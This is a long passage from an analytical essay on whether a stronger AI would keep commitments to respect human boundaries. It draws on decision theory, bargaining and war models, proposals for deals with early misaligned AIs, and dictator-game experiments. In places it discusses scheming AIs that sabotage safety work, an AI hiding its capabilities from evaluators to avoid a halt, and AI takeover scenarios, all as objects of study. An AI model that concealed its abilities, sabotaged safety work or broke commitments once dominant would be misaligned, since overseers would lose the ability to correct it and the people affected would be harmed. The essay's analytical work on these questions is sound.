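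People who were strong would want to prove it before the AI made its offer. The AI would learn nothing if they just said so, because weak people would say the same. But if they revealed the weapon or hidden backup systems that made them strong, the AI might find a way to disable those systems or that weapon. A defence that still works after the AI has studied it is therefore much more useful for deterrence than one that depends on secrecy.

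Goldstein restricts the analysis to AIs with roughly human-level power. Once one side is dramatically stronger, models of war are of little use, because that side would lose almost nothing in a conflict, like a person stepping on an anthill. People's own hidden strengths would hardly affect whether such an AI accepted their boundaries, so any caution would have to come from the possibility of a rival or hidden observer.

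## Commitments made before knowing who will be stronger

An AI that fears a stronger party has a reason for restraint, but the reason disappears once the fear does. Some writers think that an earlier uncertainty could have a more lasting effect, even on an agent that is now sure of its strength. The argument has four steps:

1. At some point, an agent doesn't know whether it will be stronger or weaker than the parties it will meet.
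2. It compares a rule under which the strong respect boundaries with one under which they take what they can. If being robbed would hurt it more than robbing others would help, it prefers the rule that protects the weak.
3. It adopts that rule.
4. It then learns that it is strong, and keeps the rule even though breaking it would now pay.

Choosing the rule is prudent, much like buying insurance. The dispute is mostly about why a strong agent would keep following it, and whether a powerful AI is ever as unsure of who will be stronger as the argument requires.

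### From moral philosophy to bargaining

In the 1950s, Harsanyi proposed that to judge a society impartially, we should ask what someone would choose if they had an equal chance of becoming any of its members. Such a person would want the highest possible average well-being. John Rawls used a similar device in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called it the veil of ignorance. People behind the veil don't know their class or talents and can't assign probabilities to ending up in any particular position. Rawls thought they would therefore choose principles that made the worst position as good as possible.

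Neither Harsanyi's theory nor Rawls's predicts what strong parties will do. Harsanyi used the idea of choosing without knowing one's position to explain moral judgments, and treated bargaining between self-interested parties as a separate subject in which threats affect the outcome. Rawls relied on people's sense of justice to make them honor the principles once they learned their positions, and an AI might not have a sense of justice.

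Critch brings the veil of ignorance back to bargaining as the last of his three protections for boundaries. An agreement behind the veil would be "acausal", meaning that the agents could reach it without contact, because each can work out what the other would decide.

### A worked example

Suppose the boundary-based default gives the strong side 0.6 of what is at stake and the weak side 0.4. If the strong side instead takes what it can, it gets 0.95, the weak side gets nothing, and the remaining 0.05 is destroyed. Let x be the probability the agent assigns in advance to being the strong side. Assume for now that the agent's choice determines both how it will treat others and how they will treat it.

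If the agent values resources in proportion to their amount, the protective rule is worth 0.6x + 0.4(1 − x) to it, and the alternative is worth 0.95x. The agent prefers the protective rule only if x is below 0.4/0.75, or about 53 percent.

At even odds, the rule is worth 0.5 and the alternative 0.475. The difference comes entirely from the 0.05 that taking destroys. If the strong could take everything without destroying any of it, an agent with even odds would be indifferent between the two, because it would gain as much by robbing as it would lose by being robbed.

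An agent with diminishing returns to resources has more reason to choose the protective rule. If it values resources by their square root, raising its share from 0.6 to 0.95 adds 0.20 to its payoff, while having 0.4 instead of nothing adds 0.63. It then prefers the protective rule as long as x, its chance of being the stronger party, is below about 76 percent. Rawls's approach favors the protective rule whatever x is, because it compares only the worst positions, and the weaker party gets 0.4 under that rule and nothing under the other.

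It isn't clear which of these describes a powerful AI. In the comments on Critch's essay, Daniel Kokotajlo doubts that value is roughly proportional to resources when superintelligences divide up the cosmos. But an AI with the insatiable goals that Mohseni describes might have returns from resources that hardly diminish.

The threshold also depends on how much the weak side holds. In this table, taking always leaves the strong side with 0.95.

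| Weak side's share under the default | Highest x, payoffs proportional to resources | Highest x, square-root payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 67% | 92% |
| 40% | 53% | 76% |
| 90% | 51% | 59% |

An agent that expects to dominate is above most of these thresholds. If x is 95 percent and the weak side would hold 0.4, the protective rule is worth 0.59 to the agent with proportional payoffs, and the alternative is worth 0.90. The agent would adopt the rule only if the weak side held less than about 5.3 percent, but it would leave holdings of up to 5 percent alone anyway, because taking them would destroy 5 percent of the total. Even with square-root payoffs, the limit for adopting the rule is only about 7.9 percent. The argument therefore adds very little protection against an AI that commits after it has good reason to expect victory.

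### Keeping the rule after the veil lifts

Suppose the agent adopted the rule at even odds and then turned out to be strong. *Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) describes a simpler case with the same structure. Omega, an honest being that can predict anyone's decisions, tosses a fair coin. On heads, Omega gives you $10,000 if it predicts that you would have paid $100 on tails. You first hear of the game after the coin has landed tails, when Omega asks for the $100.

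Before the toss, a policy of paying was worth $4,950 on average (half of $10,000 minus half of $100), while a policy of refusing was worth nothing. But you had no chance to sign a contract then, and paying now just makes you $100 poorer.

An updateless agent acts on the policy that looked best before it learned its own situation. *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (Soto, 2024) describes this as committing to maximize expected value from the perspective of one's prior, the beliefs one held before seeing the evidence. In the worked example, an updateless agent that turned out to be strong would give up the extra 0.35 because that policy looked better before it knew whether it would be strong or weak.

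Updateless agents can still learn things. In the comments on Soto's essay, Yudkowsky says that they react to new information as their earlier selves would have wanted. A strong AI of this kind would know it was strong and would use that knowledge wherever its policy allowed, but it would still follow the rule.

The main case for paying is that people disposed to pay do better on average, without needing a contract. One commenter on Nesov's post argues that if you want to be the sort of person who pays in that situation, you have to pay when it arises. The case is stronger in a symmetrical version, where Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands and gives you $10,000 if you would also have paid on the other side. Anyone who would pay on both sides then gains $9,900 whichever way the coin lands, while those who refuse get nothing. In the original version, someone who pays after seeing tails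 gets nothing back, which is closer to the position of an AI that knows it is strong.

Another argument is based on consistency. Soto points out that agents following either of the two best-known decision theories would commit to paying before the toss if they could, but would refuse afterwards if they hadn't committed. Under causal decision theory, an agent picks the action with the best effects, and under evidential decision theory, it picks the one that would be the best news (*Can you control the past?*, Carlsmith, 2021). A commenter objected that an agent can be consistent without paying. An agent that plans by working backwards from what it will later do expects to refuse, so it never makes a plan that it later breaks. Wei Dai answered that such an agent would still rewrite itself before the toss into one that pays.

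That seems right, but an AI has a motive to rewrite itself this way only for coins that haven't landed yet. If it rewrites itself after learning that it will be the stronger side, it gains nothing by extending the new policy back to whatever made it strong. It would do so only if its training or design had already made it updateless, or if it found the reasoning compelling for its own sake. Anthropic hasn't explicitly asked its Claude models to be updateless. Zvi notes in *Claude's Constitutional Structure* that the constitution Anthropic wrote for them doesn't discuss functional decision theory, a related view on which an agent treats its decision as the output of a fixed mathematical function.

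Critics also ask why anyone should plan for Omega in particular. A commenter on Nesov's post invents "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused Omega. If you might meet either one, paying Omega is the better policy only when the chance of meeting No-mega is below about 33 percent. The reply is that in the story you have already met Omega, while No-mega is only a possibility. An AI choosing a rule for its whole future doesn't know whom it will meet, and it might expect to meet parties that reward ruthlessness.

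### Whether the other side has to respond

Omega's prize depends on what you would do. The worked example similarly assumed that adopting the rule would protect the agent if it turned out to be weak. If stronger parties would treat the agent the same whether or not it adopted the rule, it gains nothing by adopting it.

Suppose adopting the rule raises the agent's chance of being left alone, when it is weak, by d. With proportional payoffs, the rule is worth adopting if

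0.4d(1 − x) > 0.35x.

At even odds, d has to be above 0.875. For example, if stronger parties would spare a ruthless agent 5 percent of the time, they would have to spare a restrained one more than 92.5 percent of the time. With square-root payoffs, d only has to be above about 0.32, which is still substantial.

For an AI facing people, the relevant alternative is a world in which people turned out stronger. People in that world would have to base their treatment of the AI on whether it would have spared them if it had been stronger, and they would have to predict this without Omega's abilities. Two AIs that could inspect each other's code might be able to make such a prediction. The argument may therefore support restraint between AIs better than restraint towards people.

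Gary Drescher, a computer scientist, argues in his book *Good and Real* (2006) that the link can exist without anyone making a prediction. He summarizes the argument in a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*. He starts with Newcomb's problem, which has two boxes, one containing $1,000 and the other closed. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the closed box only if it expects you to take that box alone. Your choice can't change what is in the closed box, but people who take it alone get the million. Drescher would take it alone even if the box were transparent and he could see the money. This version is the closest to the position of a strong agent, which also knows how things turned out before it acts.

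He then applies the same reasoning to a prisoner's dilemma. Two players get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Each gains $1 by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both are certain to find the correct solution, and each knows this, then whatever one concludes, the other will too. Each can therefore cooperate for the sake of the other's cooperation, without causing it.

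Drescher extends his argument to cases where the one you help is not the one who helps you, and this extension is the part most relevant to a dominant agent. Your decision about a weaker party may match a third party's decision about you, even if the third party never learns what you did. In his review of *Good and Real*, Clark says that Drescher derives the golden rule from enlightened self-interest in this way. Clark admires the book, but after a first reading he found the non-causal link between actions and goals counterintuitive and reserved judgement.

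Drescher's payoffs make cooperation easier to justify than it would be here. In his game, defecting gains a player $1 and the other player's cooperation is worth $99, so a player does better by cooperating if that makes the other's cooperation just over one percentage point more likely. In the worked example with even odds and proportional payoffs, the increase would have to be 87.5 percentage points.

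Drescher also acknowledges that his argument assumes fully rational agents who know that the others are fully rational. In 2009, he knew of no entirely satisfactory treatment of more limited reasoners. A dominant AI might be rational enough, but it could doubt that anyone else faces the same decision. If it asks what an agent with nobody above it should do, its answer matches only the answers of other agents at the top, and none of them has power over it. It gets a reason for restraint only if it asks a more general question, such as how the strong should treat the weak, and expects some still stronger party to answer the same question about it. (Soares's doubts about who could afford to reward restraint apply to any such party as well.)

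### How far back to place the veil

Which question the agent asks depends on how much of its knowledge it sets aside. Carlsmith favors giving up causal decision theory, but finds it extremely unclear what state of knowledge one should judge policies from.

One option is to start from what the AI believed when it first began making its own decisions. By then, its training data would probably have told it that software can be copied and run quickly, and that many people expected AI to overtake them. Its x could already be far above 76 percent. (If it made a promise at that point, it would be a party that already knew its power was rising, which raises separate problems.)

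The commitment could also be judged from an earlier position, where the agent could as easily have turned out to be a person as an AI. The protective rule does much better from there. But no AI ever occupied that position, so the argument requires it to honor a choice it could never have made. A defender can reply that every agent has to start from some prior, and that an impartial one is no stranger than any other. That is fair, but it gives an AI with a different prior no reason to switch. Developers could try to train an AI to reason impartially, but its restraint would then depend on their success in shaping its values.

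A compromise would have the agent set aside its observations but keep whatever it can work out by reasoning. A commenter on Soto's essay favors this because it never gives an agent a reason to avoid thinking clearly. Soto doubts that the two kinds of knowledge separate neatly, or that other agents would all adopt the same policy. The compromise also might not help people much, because if an AI could work out by reasoning alone that designed minds usually surpass evolved ones, it would still expect to be the stronger side.

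To strike bargains with all kinds of minds, including human ones, before knowing who will be stronger, most superintelligences would have to converge on a similar degree of updatelessness and reason from behind roughly the same veil of ignorance. Soto thinks this is less than 50 percent likely.

### Which boundaries the rule would protect

An impartial agent wouldn't necessarily choose existing boundaries. If its payoff is the square root of its share and it has even odds of being on either side, the 60–40 default is worth 0.704 to it and an even split is worth 0.707. Rawls's approach also favors the even split, because the worst-off party gets 0.5 instead of 0.4. Existing boundaries therefore need some other advantage. They might be easier for strangers to recognize without talking, as Critch suggests, or encourage people to produce more by letting them keep the results.

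The agent might also protect only the tightest boundaries. In the table above, an agent with square-root payoffs protects a weak side that holds 10 percent even when its own chance of being strong is as high as 92 percent, but it stops protecting a weak side that holds 90 percent when that chance reaches 59 percent. In Nesov's example of the farmer, it might agree to spare the farmer's body and house but not the farm.

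What the rule protects also depends on whom the agent might have been. If it could have been any living thing, the rule would protect anthills as well as houses, and a strong agent would have to give up a great deal. If it could only have been a being able to reason about such rules, people seem to qualify. But an AI might set the standard higher and exclude people, much as people who accept veil-of-ignorance arguments among themselves have often left out animals.

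### Commitment races

The argument works best when an agent commits early, before it learns that it is strong. But early commitments can also be aggressive. *The Commitment Races problem* (Kokotajlo, 2019) considers agents that choose entirely by expected consequences. They make threats whenever they expect the victim to give in without retaliating, and they give in to credible threats themselves, unless their reputation matters enough. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head straight for each other, and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins because the other then has to swerve. The outcome depends on which driver learns of the other's commitment before making one, not on who commits first in time.

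Kokotajlo describes going updateless as making a lot of commitments at once, so agents may rush to do it before they have thought carefully. In one example, two AIs each decide early on to punish bullies severely. One considers any demand beyond the Nash bargaining solution to be bullying, while the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution as its standard. When they meet years later, they go to all-out war.

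Commitments to boundaries could fail in the same way. Two AIs might both resolve to fight anyone who crosses a boundary, but disagree about whether a stream belongs to the farm it supplies. Each would then see itself as the defender.

One objection is that a capable AI would foresee this problem and choose a better commitment. Kokotajlo replies that agents would all benefit from thinking longer, but each has a reason to commit before the others do. Another objection is that costly fights and submission to threats are fairly rare among people. He answers that an AI could commit itself just by changing its code, that some AIs might be harder to retaliate against, and that people do behave this way to some extent, especially under anarchy. He makes these claims tentatively and isn't certain the problem is big.

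Yudkowsky is more optimistic about updateless agents. He thinks a rational agent should never need to avoid information, unless another agent is willing to accept a loss to punish it for learning. Soto agrees that updateless agents can learn, but says they have to decide in advance which information may change their actions, and that agents with different priors will decide differently. Soto also doubts that intelligence alone solves this. Being smarter helps a player beat a human at Go but not a copy of itself, and smarter bargainers get better at tricking each other as well as at cooperating.

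These replies don't settle the outcome between AIs of similar strength. People facing a dominant AI are in a worse position, because if the AI would lose little in winning a fight, it can commit early to taking what it wants and accept an occasional fight.

### Commitments that an agent can revise

An agent that commits early may not have thought of everything that matters. In *Open-minded updatelessness*, Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023) ask what such an agent should do when it later thinks of a possibility that would have changed its original choice.

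In one example, Alice plays Chicken against a predictor who works out her policy before moving. If she always drives straight, an ordinary predictor swerves and she gets 0. If her policy is to swerve whenever the predictor drives straight, the predictor drives straight and she gets −1. A crash gives her −10. She therefore commits to driving straight. The predictor drives straight anyway, and only then does Alice consider that some predictors might be crazy and never swerve.

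A closed-minded Alice keeps going, but an open-minded Alice first asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start, had she thought of them. She then follows the policy that would have been best from that starting point, which means swerving if the probability is above one in ten.

An ordinary predictor can exploit this by deliberately driving straight to give her the idea. She then gets −1, whereas a closed-minded Alice would have got 0. Macé and colleagues also describe a version that refuses to revise its policy when doing so would expose it to this trick, but that version crashes into predictors who really are crazy. Macé and colleagues prefer to accept some exploitation.

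Demski (2024) also supports revisable commitments in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (updateless decision theory). The paper starts from a version of counterfactual mugging in which Omega asks for money repeatedly after a single coin toss. A strong AI would face something similar, since it might become strong only once but have to hold back every year afterwards. With a single prize of $10,000 and requests for $100, always paying stops being worthwhile if there will be more than 100 requests. An agent that had expected only one request would have reason to reconsider.

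Revision could also undo a commitment to respect boundaries. Suppose an AI with proportional payoffs adopted the protective rule in the worked example because it thought it had an even chance of being the strong side. Learning that it is strong doesn't release it from the rule. But if it then thinks of something it had never considered, such as how easy it is to copy designed minds, and decides its chance should have been 54 percent, the rule no longer binds it. An AI that wanted to be released might be good at finding such considerations. Other considerations would strengthen the commitment. For example, if the AI had never thought about civilizations much older than its own, doing so might lower its estimate of its chance of being the strong side.

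## Binding a party whose power is still growing

An AI that makes a commitment only in its own reasoning can reason its way out of it. People dealing with an AI that is not yet dominant would want a firmer promise, one that will still hold once it is dominant. The obstacle is a commitment problem, in which a party cannot bind itself now to terms it will later have the power and the motive to break.

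### Why the declining side may attack

Suppose people and an AI divide output worth 100 this year and 100 next year. People own 70 percent of everything. They would have an 80 percent chance of winning a war this year but only a 5 percent chance next year, because the AI will have grown. A war destroys a fifth of the output from the year it is fought onward, and the winner keeps the rest.

| | People | AI |
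|---|---|---|
| War this year | 128 | 32 |
| Peace without a binding promise | at most 124 | at least 76 |
| Boundary-based default in both years | 140 | 60 |

If people wait, the AI can let them have all 100 of this year's output. But next year it could expect 76 from a war, so it will leave people no more than 24. It may leave them as little as 4, which is what they could expect from fighting then. People therefore get at most 124 by waiting, which is less than they can expect from attacking now.

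Both sides would prefer the boundary-based default to this war. But people can foresee that next year the AI could cut their share from 70 to 4 without provoking them to fight.

Fearon stresses that the declining side attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept, not because it expects the other side to attack later. This can happen even when neither side is mistaken about the other's strength or motives, so better information wouldn't help.

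Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, calculates how large a shift in power is enough to rule out peace between patient sides whose dispute continues indefinitely. If war destroys a fraction d of what is at stake, no peaceful arrangement can hold when one side's chance of winning is about to jump by more than d/(1 − d). This threshold is 25 percentage points for a war that destroys a fifth of the stakes. If war destroys half, the threshold is 100 points, which no jump can exceed.

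Powell finds the same threshold in two other situations. In one, whoever attacks first gains an advantage, so a side that keeps talking gives that advantage to its opponent. If a side's chance of winning is more than 25 percentage points higher when it attacks first than when it is attacked, a war that destroys a fifth of what is in dispute is again unavoidable. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but who would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Repeated dealings don't help them, because the loser can't retaliate.

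The other situation is bargaining over something that is itself a source of power. In 1939, Finland refused to cede some tiny islands to the Soviet Union, partly because the Finns expected Stalin to use them to press for more. Powell reports a surprising result of Fearon's that the sides in such cases never fight if small concessions change the balance of power only slightly. Instead, the growing side makes a series of demands, each of which the other side is barely willing to accept. A concession causes war only if it shifts the balance abruptly.

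### Why people and AIs might face this problem

Goldstein gives three reasons to expect large shifts of power towards AI. More data and computing power improve AI models fairly predictably, so continued investment should keep making them stronger. Some abilities have appeared abruptly as models grew. And AI systems may increasingly improve other AI systems, which could make progress explosive. Rapid change also leaves the declining side less time to arm, find allies or reach a settlement. An AI that foresaw an attack might strike first.

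People and AIs would likely negotiate over whether AIs may improve themselves and whether people may keep an off switch, and either agreement could itself shift power. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise over self-improvement, because even a limited right to improve would let AIs become a little more powerful. Fearon's result suggests that this is too pessimistic about war, since small enough steps need not cause one. But people's boundaries could still erode, because people could give up most of what they own through a series of concessions, none of which was worth fighting over. And if AIs can speed up their own improvement, even a small concession might have a large effect.

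This problem is worse because an AI's strength is hard to judge. Besides the reasons for disagreement described earlier, Goldstein points out that AI systems are hard to interpret, behave unpredictably in new surroundings, and may draw different conclusions than people do from the same evidence. If people can't tell how fast an AI's power is growing, they don't know how long it will have a reason to keep its word.

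Goldstein also worries that a war, once begun, would be hard to limit. In his game, each side gets 0.4 if both hold back and 0.1 if both wage total war. If only one holds back, it gets nothing and the other gets 0.3. Each side therefore holds back only if it thinks the other is more than 50 percent likely to do so. Human enemies have often held back by recognising the same stopping points, such as a coastline or the distinction between soldiers and civilians. AIs may have no civilians, cities or territory of their own, and their data centers may be inside human cities.

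The boundary-based default is easier to keep if each side has boundaries that the other can recognise and might violate in return. Goldstein suggests giving AIs a territory, perhaps Antarctica. He may underrate the boundaries AIs already have, such as data center walls and firewalls. But an AI that can copy itself elsewhere loses less when someone breaks through them, so the threat of retaliation in kind would still deter it less than it would deter humans.

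Goldstein also proposes capping the growth of AI capabilities and ruling out recursive self-improvement. In the two-year example, these limits would directly address the cause of the attack, since people attack only because the AI is about to become more powerful.

### When people would stop the transition

Mohseni considers a milder response than war. In a two-period version of the model described earlier, people and an AI first reach an agreement while the AI still depends on people. People can then halt the transition to a more capable, independent AI and keep the existing terms. If they let it continue, the two sides bargain again once the AI is stronger.

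People halt when they expect the later agreement to be worse for them than the current one. A halt becomes more likely as the AI's future independence and bargaining power rise, and as failed talks become more damaging to people. The halt is wasteful if some later division would have left at least one side better off and neither worse off.

In Mohseni's numerical example, the AI becomes 50 times as capable between the two periods. Mohseni tries 1,681 combinations of later independence and bargaining power and varies the weight the AI puts on human welfare.

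| Weight on human welfare | Combinations with a wasteful halt |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 86% |
| 0.99 | 43% |
| 0.998 or more | none |

As in Mohseni's other calculations, these aren't probabilities. Moderate care makes wasteful halts more common because it improves the first agreement, which gives people more to lose. With a weight of 0.8, people start with all the resources. The resources they hold become more productive, so 30 percent would later keep them just as well off, and the far more capable AI could use the other 70 percent. But people still halt when they don't expect to be left with 30 percent.

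If the AI could bind itself in the first period to a later share, the wasteful halts would disappear. Whenever both sides preferred some share to a halt, the AI would promise that share, and people would let the transition go ahead.

People have to settle the terms of the AI's promise while they can still refuse to go on. Mohseni notes that any device for binding the AI is itself the result of a bargain, and reflects the parties' strength when they make it. In the two-year example, even a perfectly enforceable treaty signed next year would give people between 4 and 24, because by then the AI would have no reason to sign anything better for them.

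They also have to know when that time is running out. Mohseni shows that if people would halt any AI they knew to be highly capable, such an AI has a reason to hide its ability, even if it cares about people. Suppose continuing is worth 10 to the AI and evaluators catch concealment 60 percent of the time. Hiding its ability then gives the AI an expected gain of 4, so it hides if the effort of doing so is a loss of less than 4. As long as highly capable AIs are fairly rare, people will let apparently weak ones continue, and some of those will be highly capable. Mohseni therefore advises against basing the decision to halt on capability alone.

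### What could hold the promise later

An outside enforcer, such as a court or a stronger state, can make an AI keep an agreement only while the enforcer is stronger than the AI. To remain effective as the AI gains power, the enforcer would have to grow as fast as the AI does.

The AI might have a reason to allow this because, as Fearon points out, a growing side can gain by limiting its new strength or transferring some of it, since this may save it from attack. In the two-year example, suppose the AI gives people enough chips or weapons to keep their chance of winning a war next year at 35 percent. People can then expect at least 28 next year, which raises the value of waiting to the 128 they would get from war. The AI can get as much as 72, compared with 32 from war. The transfer changes the later balance of power, so it doesn't rely on the AI's honesty. But it works by preventing the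 AI from becoming dominant, so it doesn't restrain an AI that already is.

Douglass North and Barry Weingast argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* (1989) that constitutional limits can make a ruler's promises credible. Their case is England after the Glorious Revolution of 1688. The Stuart kings forced subjects to lend them money and often failed to repay it on time. After 1688, the king needed Parliament's consent to raise taxes, and Parliament had shown that it could replace him. Lenders trusted the new arrangement enough that government debt rose from about £1 million in 1688 to nearly £17 million in 1697.

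The rules held because the king still depended on the people the rules protected. An AI that needed no taxes and feared no army would have no such reason to obey a constitution. Limits might last longer if they stopped the AI from becoming independent, for instance by barring it from owning chip factories or weapons, but they too would fail once the AI could take those by force.

With a hostage or deposit, the AI would hand over something valuable that it would lose if it broke its word. In the two-year example, the AI saves 66 by cutting people's share from 70 to 4, so the deposit would have to be worth more than 66 to it. A party that has yet to grow may not own anything that valuable. The deposit would also have to be something the AI couldn't take back or replace once it was dominant. A dominant AI could take the deposit back unless people could destroy it first or it consisted of something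 force can't recover, such as their willing cooperation. Holding a copy of the AI hostage would do little to deter it if it had other copies.

Verifiable design would put the restraint inside the AI. If people could confirm that an AI was unable to break a particular promise, or would never choose to, they wouldn't need to overpower it later. The restraint could survive any change in the balance of power, but only if the check were reliable and the AI neither removed the restraint nor built a successor without it. Goldstein's points about opaque systems and unfamiliar surroundings give reason to doubt that people can check today's AIs this way. An AI would be most tempted to break the promise when it was dominant for the first time, a situation that no test had reproduced.

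An AI needs no enforcer if its values make it want to keep the promise, whether because it cares about people or because it cares about keeping its word. In Mohseni's example, a weight on human welfare of about 0.995 is enough for people to let the transition continue even if the AI becomes fully independent and has all the bargaining power. A dislike of breaking promises would be less secure if its strength were fixed. A dislike just strong enough to outweigh a gain of 66 would fail once economic growth raised the gain to 6,600. An AI that refused to consider breaking a promise, however large the gain, would be safer. Either kind of value can still bind an AI that has become dominant, but people have to know that the AI has it before they give up the power to stop it.

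### Deals with early AIs

Proposals from 2025 and 2026 concern AIs that are still too weak to take over. Redwood Research's *Making deals with early schemers* considers misaligned AIs that cooperate for strategic reasons while sabotaging safety work when they can. An early schemer has at most about a 1 percent chance of gaining significant control of the future, and it can expect more capable models to replace it, perhaps with different goals. Under a deal, people would pay it to show how it is misaligned, stop its sabotage and report security flaws, to help prevent a more dangerous successor from taking over.

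In such a deal, the early AI is the party whose power is declining. Once it has revealed what it knows, people may have no further use for it and could refuse to pay. Redwood Research therefore identifies the credibility of human promises as the main obstacle.

Suppose an AI would give up a 1 percent chance of controlling everything by making a deal, and thinks there is a 25 percent chance that people will deliver what they promised. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people have to offer it more than 4 percent of everything. If it values a share at the square root of the share's size, just over 0.16 percent is enough. If its chance of taking control were above 25 percent, even an offer of everything would be too little in either case. Redwood Research adds that implausibly generous offers may reduce credibility.

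People can most easily keep a promise to an AI by fulfilling it at once. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs*, a LessWrong analysis, favors short-term payments that the AI can verify and people can't take back. A reward the AI can use immediately is more credible than money in an account that people could later freeze or confiscate. The analysis also suggests that people might not see robbing an AI as a threat to their own property, because they could easily draw a line between humans and AIs. This is the reverse of the worry that AIs would draw the same line against people.

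Promises about the distant future are harder because a company can't commit future governments, let alone humanity, to handing over part of the universe. Redwood Research proposes a foundation whose trustees would hold money for the AI and represent its interests, so that the AI wouldn't have to rely on the company's goodwill. Much of the payment would stay in escrow until people had better tools for checking whether the AI had kept its side of the deal. The foundation would still depend on courts and on people remaining in control, but this would give an AI that expects to be paid a reason to help keep people in control.

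An AI's promises are most credible when people can check the results immediately. An AI that claims it can hide its reasoning from monitors can demonstrate this, and engineers can test a security flaw it reports. People can't immediately tell whether it has stopped subtly sabotaging research, or whether it will refrain from seizing power next year. Escrow helps with past sabotage, since investigators can examine the records later, but it is much less useful against a takeover, because an AI that succeeds no longer has to fear their verdict.

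An AI may not believe an offer is real. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* observes that people routinely lie to AIs when testing them, and that developers control much of what AIs see and believe. In Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs*, Lukas Finnveden proposes that companies announce an "honesty string", a phrase they would include only in messages that follow their honesty policy. AIs would learn of it in training, and companies would by default block outsiders from using it. If an AI were harmed by helping a company, the company would also try to compensate it, especially if the company had deceived it.

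A phrase like this can identify an official promise, but the AI still has to trust the company. Finnveden favors simple rules because it is easier to tell whether they apply, and he suggests that moral reasons to honor a promise could make it more credible. The LessWrong analysis argues that an AI doing advanced AI research would know how hard particular evidence is to fake. But it concedes that current AIs have no secure source of information and developers can already implant plausible false beliefs in them fairly well. It suggests considering a halt to some research on implanting beliefs, though safety tests often depend on deceiving the AI.

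A deal with an early AI doesn't bind a successor with different goals, even if both sides honor it. If that successor is already strong enough to take over, people may have nothing to offer that it couldn't take. The early AI's help can therefore protect people mainly by letting them find and stop such a successor before it becomes that strong.

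## Experiments with people of unequal power

Economists have tested parts of bargaining theory by having people bargain for real money. The participants are mostly students who don't know whom they are paired with and typically earn less than $40, so the results are a poor guide to what an AI would do with the world at stake. But they can suggest why people depart from the theory's predictions, and they are fairly direct evidence of how humans might react to an AI.

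### Taking when nobody can retaliate

In a dictator game, one person divides some money and the other has no say. Usually the dictator can only give, and more than 60 percent give something. Many economists read this as a sign that people care about fairness. *On the Interpretation of Giving in Dictator Games* (List, 2007) tested that reading by also letting some dictators take money from the other person.

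The participants were all University of Maryland undergraduates. List gave each of them $5 and gave the dictators another $5. Some dictators could only give money to their partner, some could also take $1 from the partner, and some could take all of the partner's $5. Each dictator made one choice, and the partner could not respond.

| What the dictator could do | Dictators | Share who gave | Median choice | Average |
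|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give up to $5 | 24 | 71% | gave $1.00 | gave $1.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take $1 | 46 | 35% | neither | gave $0.33 |
| Give up to $5 or take up to $5 | 50 | 10% | took $4.50 | took $2.48 |

Dictators who could take everything took half on average, but few took close to that amount. More than half of the dictators took at least $4.50, five gave money away, and the rest took less than $1 each on average. The outcome for people facing a single dominant AI would depend on which of these behaviors that AI had, not on the average.

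The option to take also changed how dictators treated giving. List suggests that people infer what others expect of them from the available choices. Keeping everything is the greediest choice when a dictator can only give, but it looks moderate when the dictator can also take. Bardsley (2008) also found in *Dictator game giving* that a taking option could reverse people's generosity, and suggests that the giving may be an artifact of the experiment. This is a problem for any default that relies on the strong side's sense of decency, because gaining the power to take may change what seems decent.

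Some dictators evidently disliked taking. List considers the possibility that this dislike had a fixed strength, so they would take whenever the gain was large enough to outweigh it. Nearly twice as many dictators took the maximum when it was $5 as when it was $1, which fits this idea. If it is right, restraint over $5 is weak evidence of restraint over anything much larger.

People seem more reluctant to take from others than to withhold from them. In later dictator games with the same possible final payoffs but different starting amounts, recipients tended to end up with more when the dictator had to take more to reach a given result. This reluctance would support a boundary-based default because it depends on where the money starts, but an AI would have it only if its training had put it there.

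### Taking when the victim can destroy the prize

In *The Behavioral Impact of Emotions in a Power to Take Game*, Bosman and van Winden (1999) paired 78 participants, nearly all of them University of Amsterdam undergraduates, after each had earned about the same amount in a computer task. In each pair, a taker claimed a percentage of the responder's earnings. The responder could then destroy any part of their own earnings before the taker collected. Each pair played once, and the experimenters could not see who had chosen what.

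A responder who cares only about money destroys nothing as long as the taker leaves something, so the taker should claim 99 percent. But revenge costs the responder less as the claim rises. If the taker claims 70 percent, a responder who destroys everything gives up the remaining 30 percent to deprive the taker of 70 percent. If the taker claims 90 percent, the responder gives up only 10 percent.

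Takers claimed 58.5 percent on average, and the median claim was two-thirds. None of the 20 responders who faced a claim below 70 percent destroyed anything. Of the 19 who faced a claim of 70 percent or more, eight destroyed earnings, and seven of those eight destroyed all or nearly all of what they had earned. The eight reported much more irritation and contempt than the other responders.

Takers generally said that they wanted to make as much money as possible and avoided extreme claims because they expected responders to destroy their earnings. Bosman and van Winden estimated how the chance of destruction rises with the claim. Based on that estimate, a taker who cared only about money should have claimed roughly 65 percent, which is almost exactly the median claim. A few takers did hold back on principle, but self-interest can explain most of the restraint.

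The power to destroy seems to have curbed the greediest takers without protecting property in general. More than half of List's dictators took at least 90 percent of what they could, compared with three of the 39 takers in Amsterdam, but the average claim was no lower in Amsterdam. The comparison is rough because List's dictators started out richer than their partners and had not worked for the money.

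This result may carry over to an AI better than List's does, because the restraint came from the victims' anger rather than the takers' sense of fairness. In the bargaining example with binding threats, it wasn't clear that humans would bother to resist an AI if they would get nothing either way. In Amsterdam, some people resisted even though it lost them money. An AI with no sense of fairness could learn to expect this and ask for less.

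This protection has limits. Eleven of the 19 responders who faced the highest claims destroyed nothing, and some said they were tempted but needed the money too badly. People might be even less willing to destroy food or power plants they depended on. The rules of the game also prevented anyone from seizing property before its owners could destroy it, but an AI might be able to do so.

Punishment by an outsider may be less effective. In another experiment, a third person could punish a dictator who took from the recipient. Many dictators still made the most selfish choice available, even though third parties punished it more than they did in a version of the game where dictators could not take.

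### Bargaining before an unequal contest

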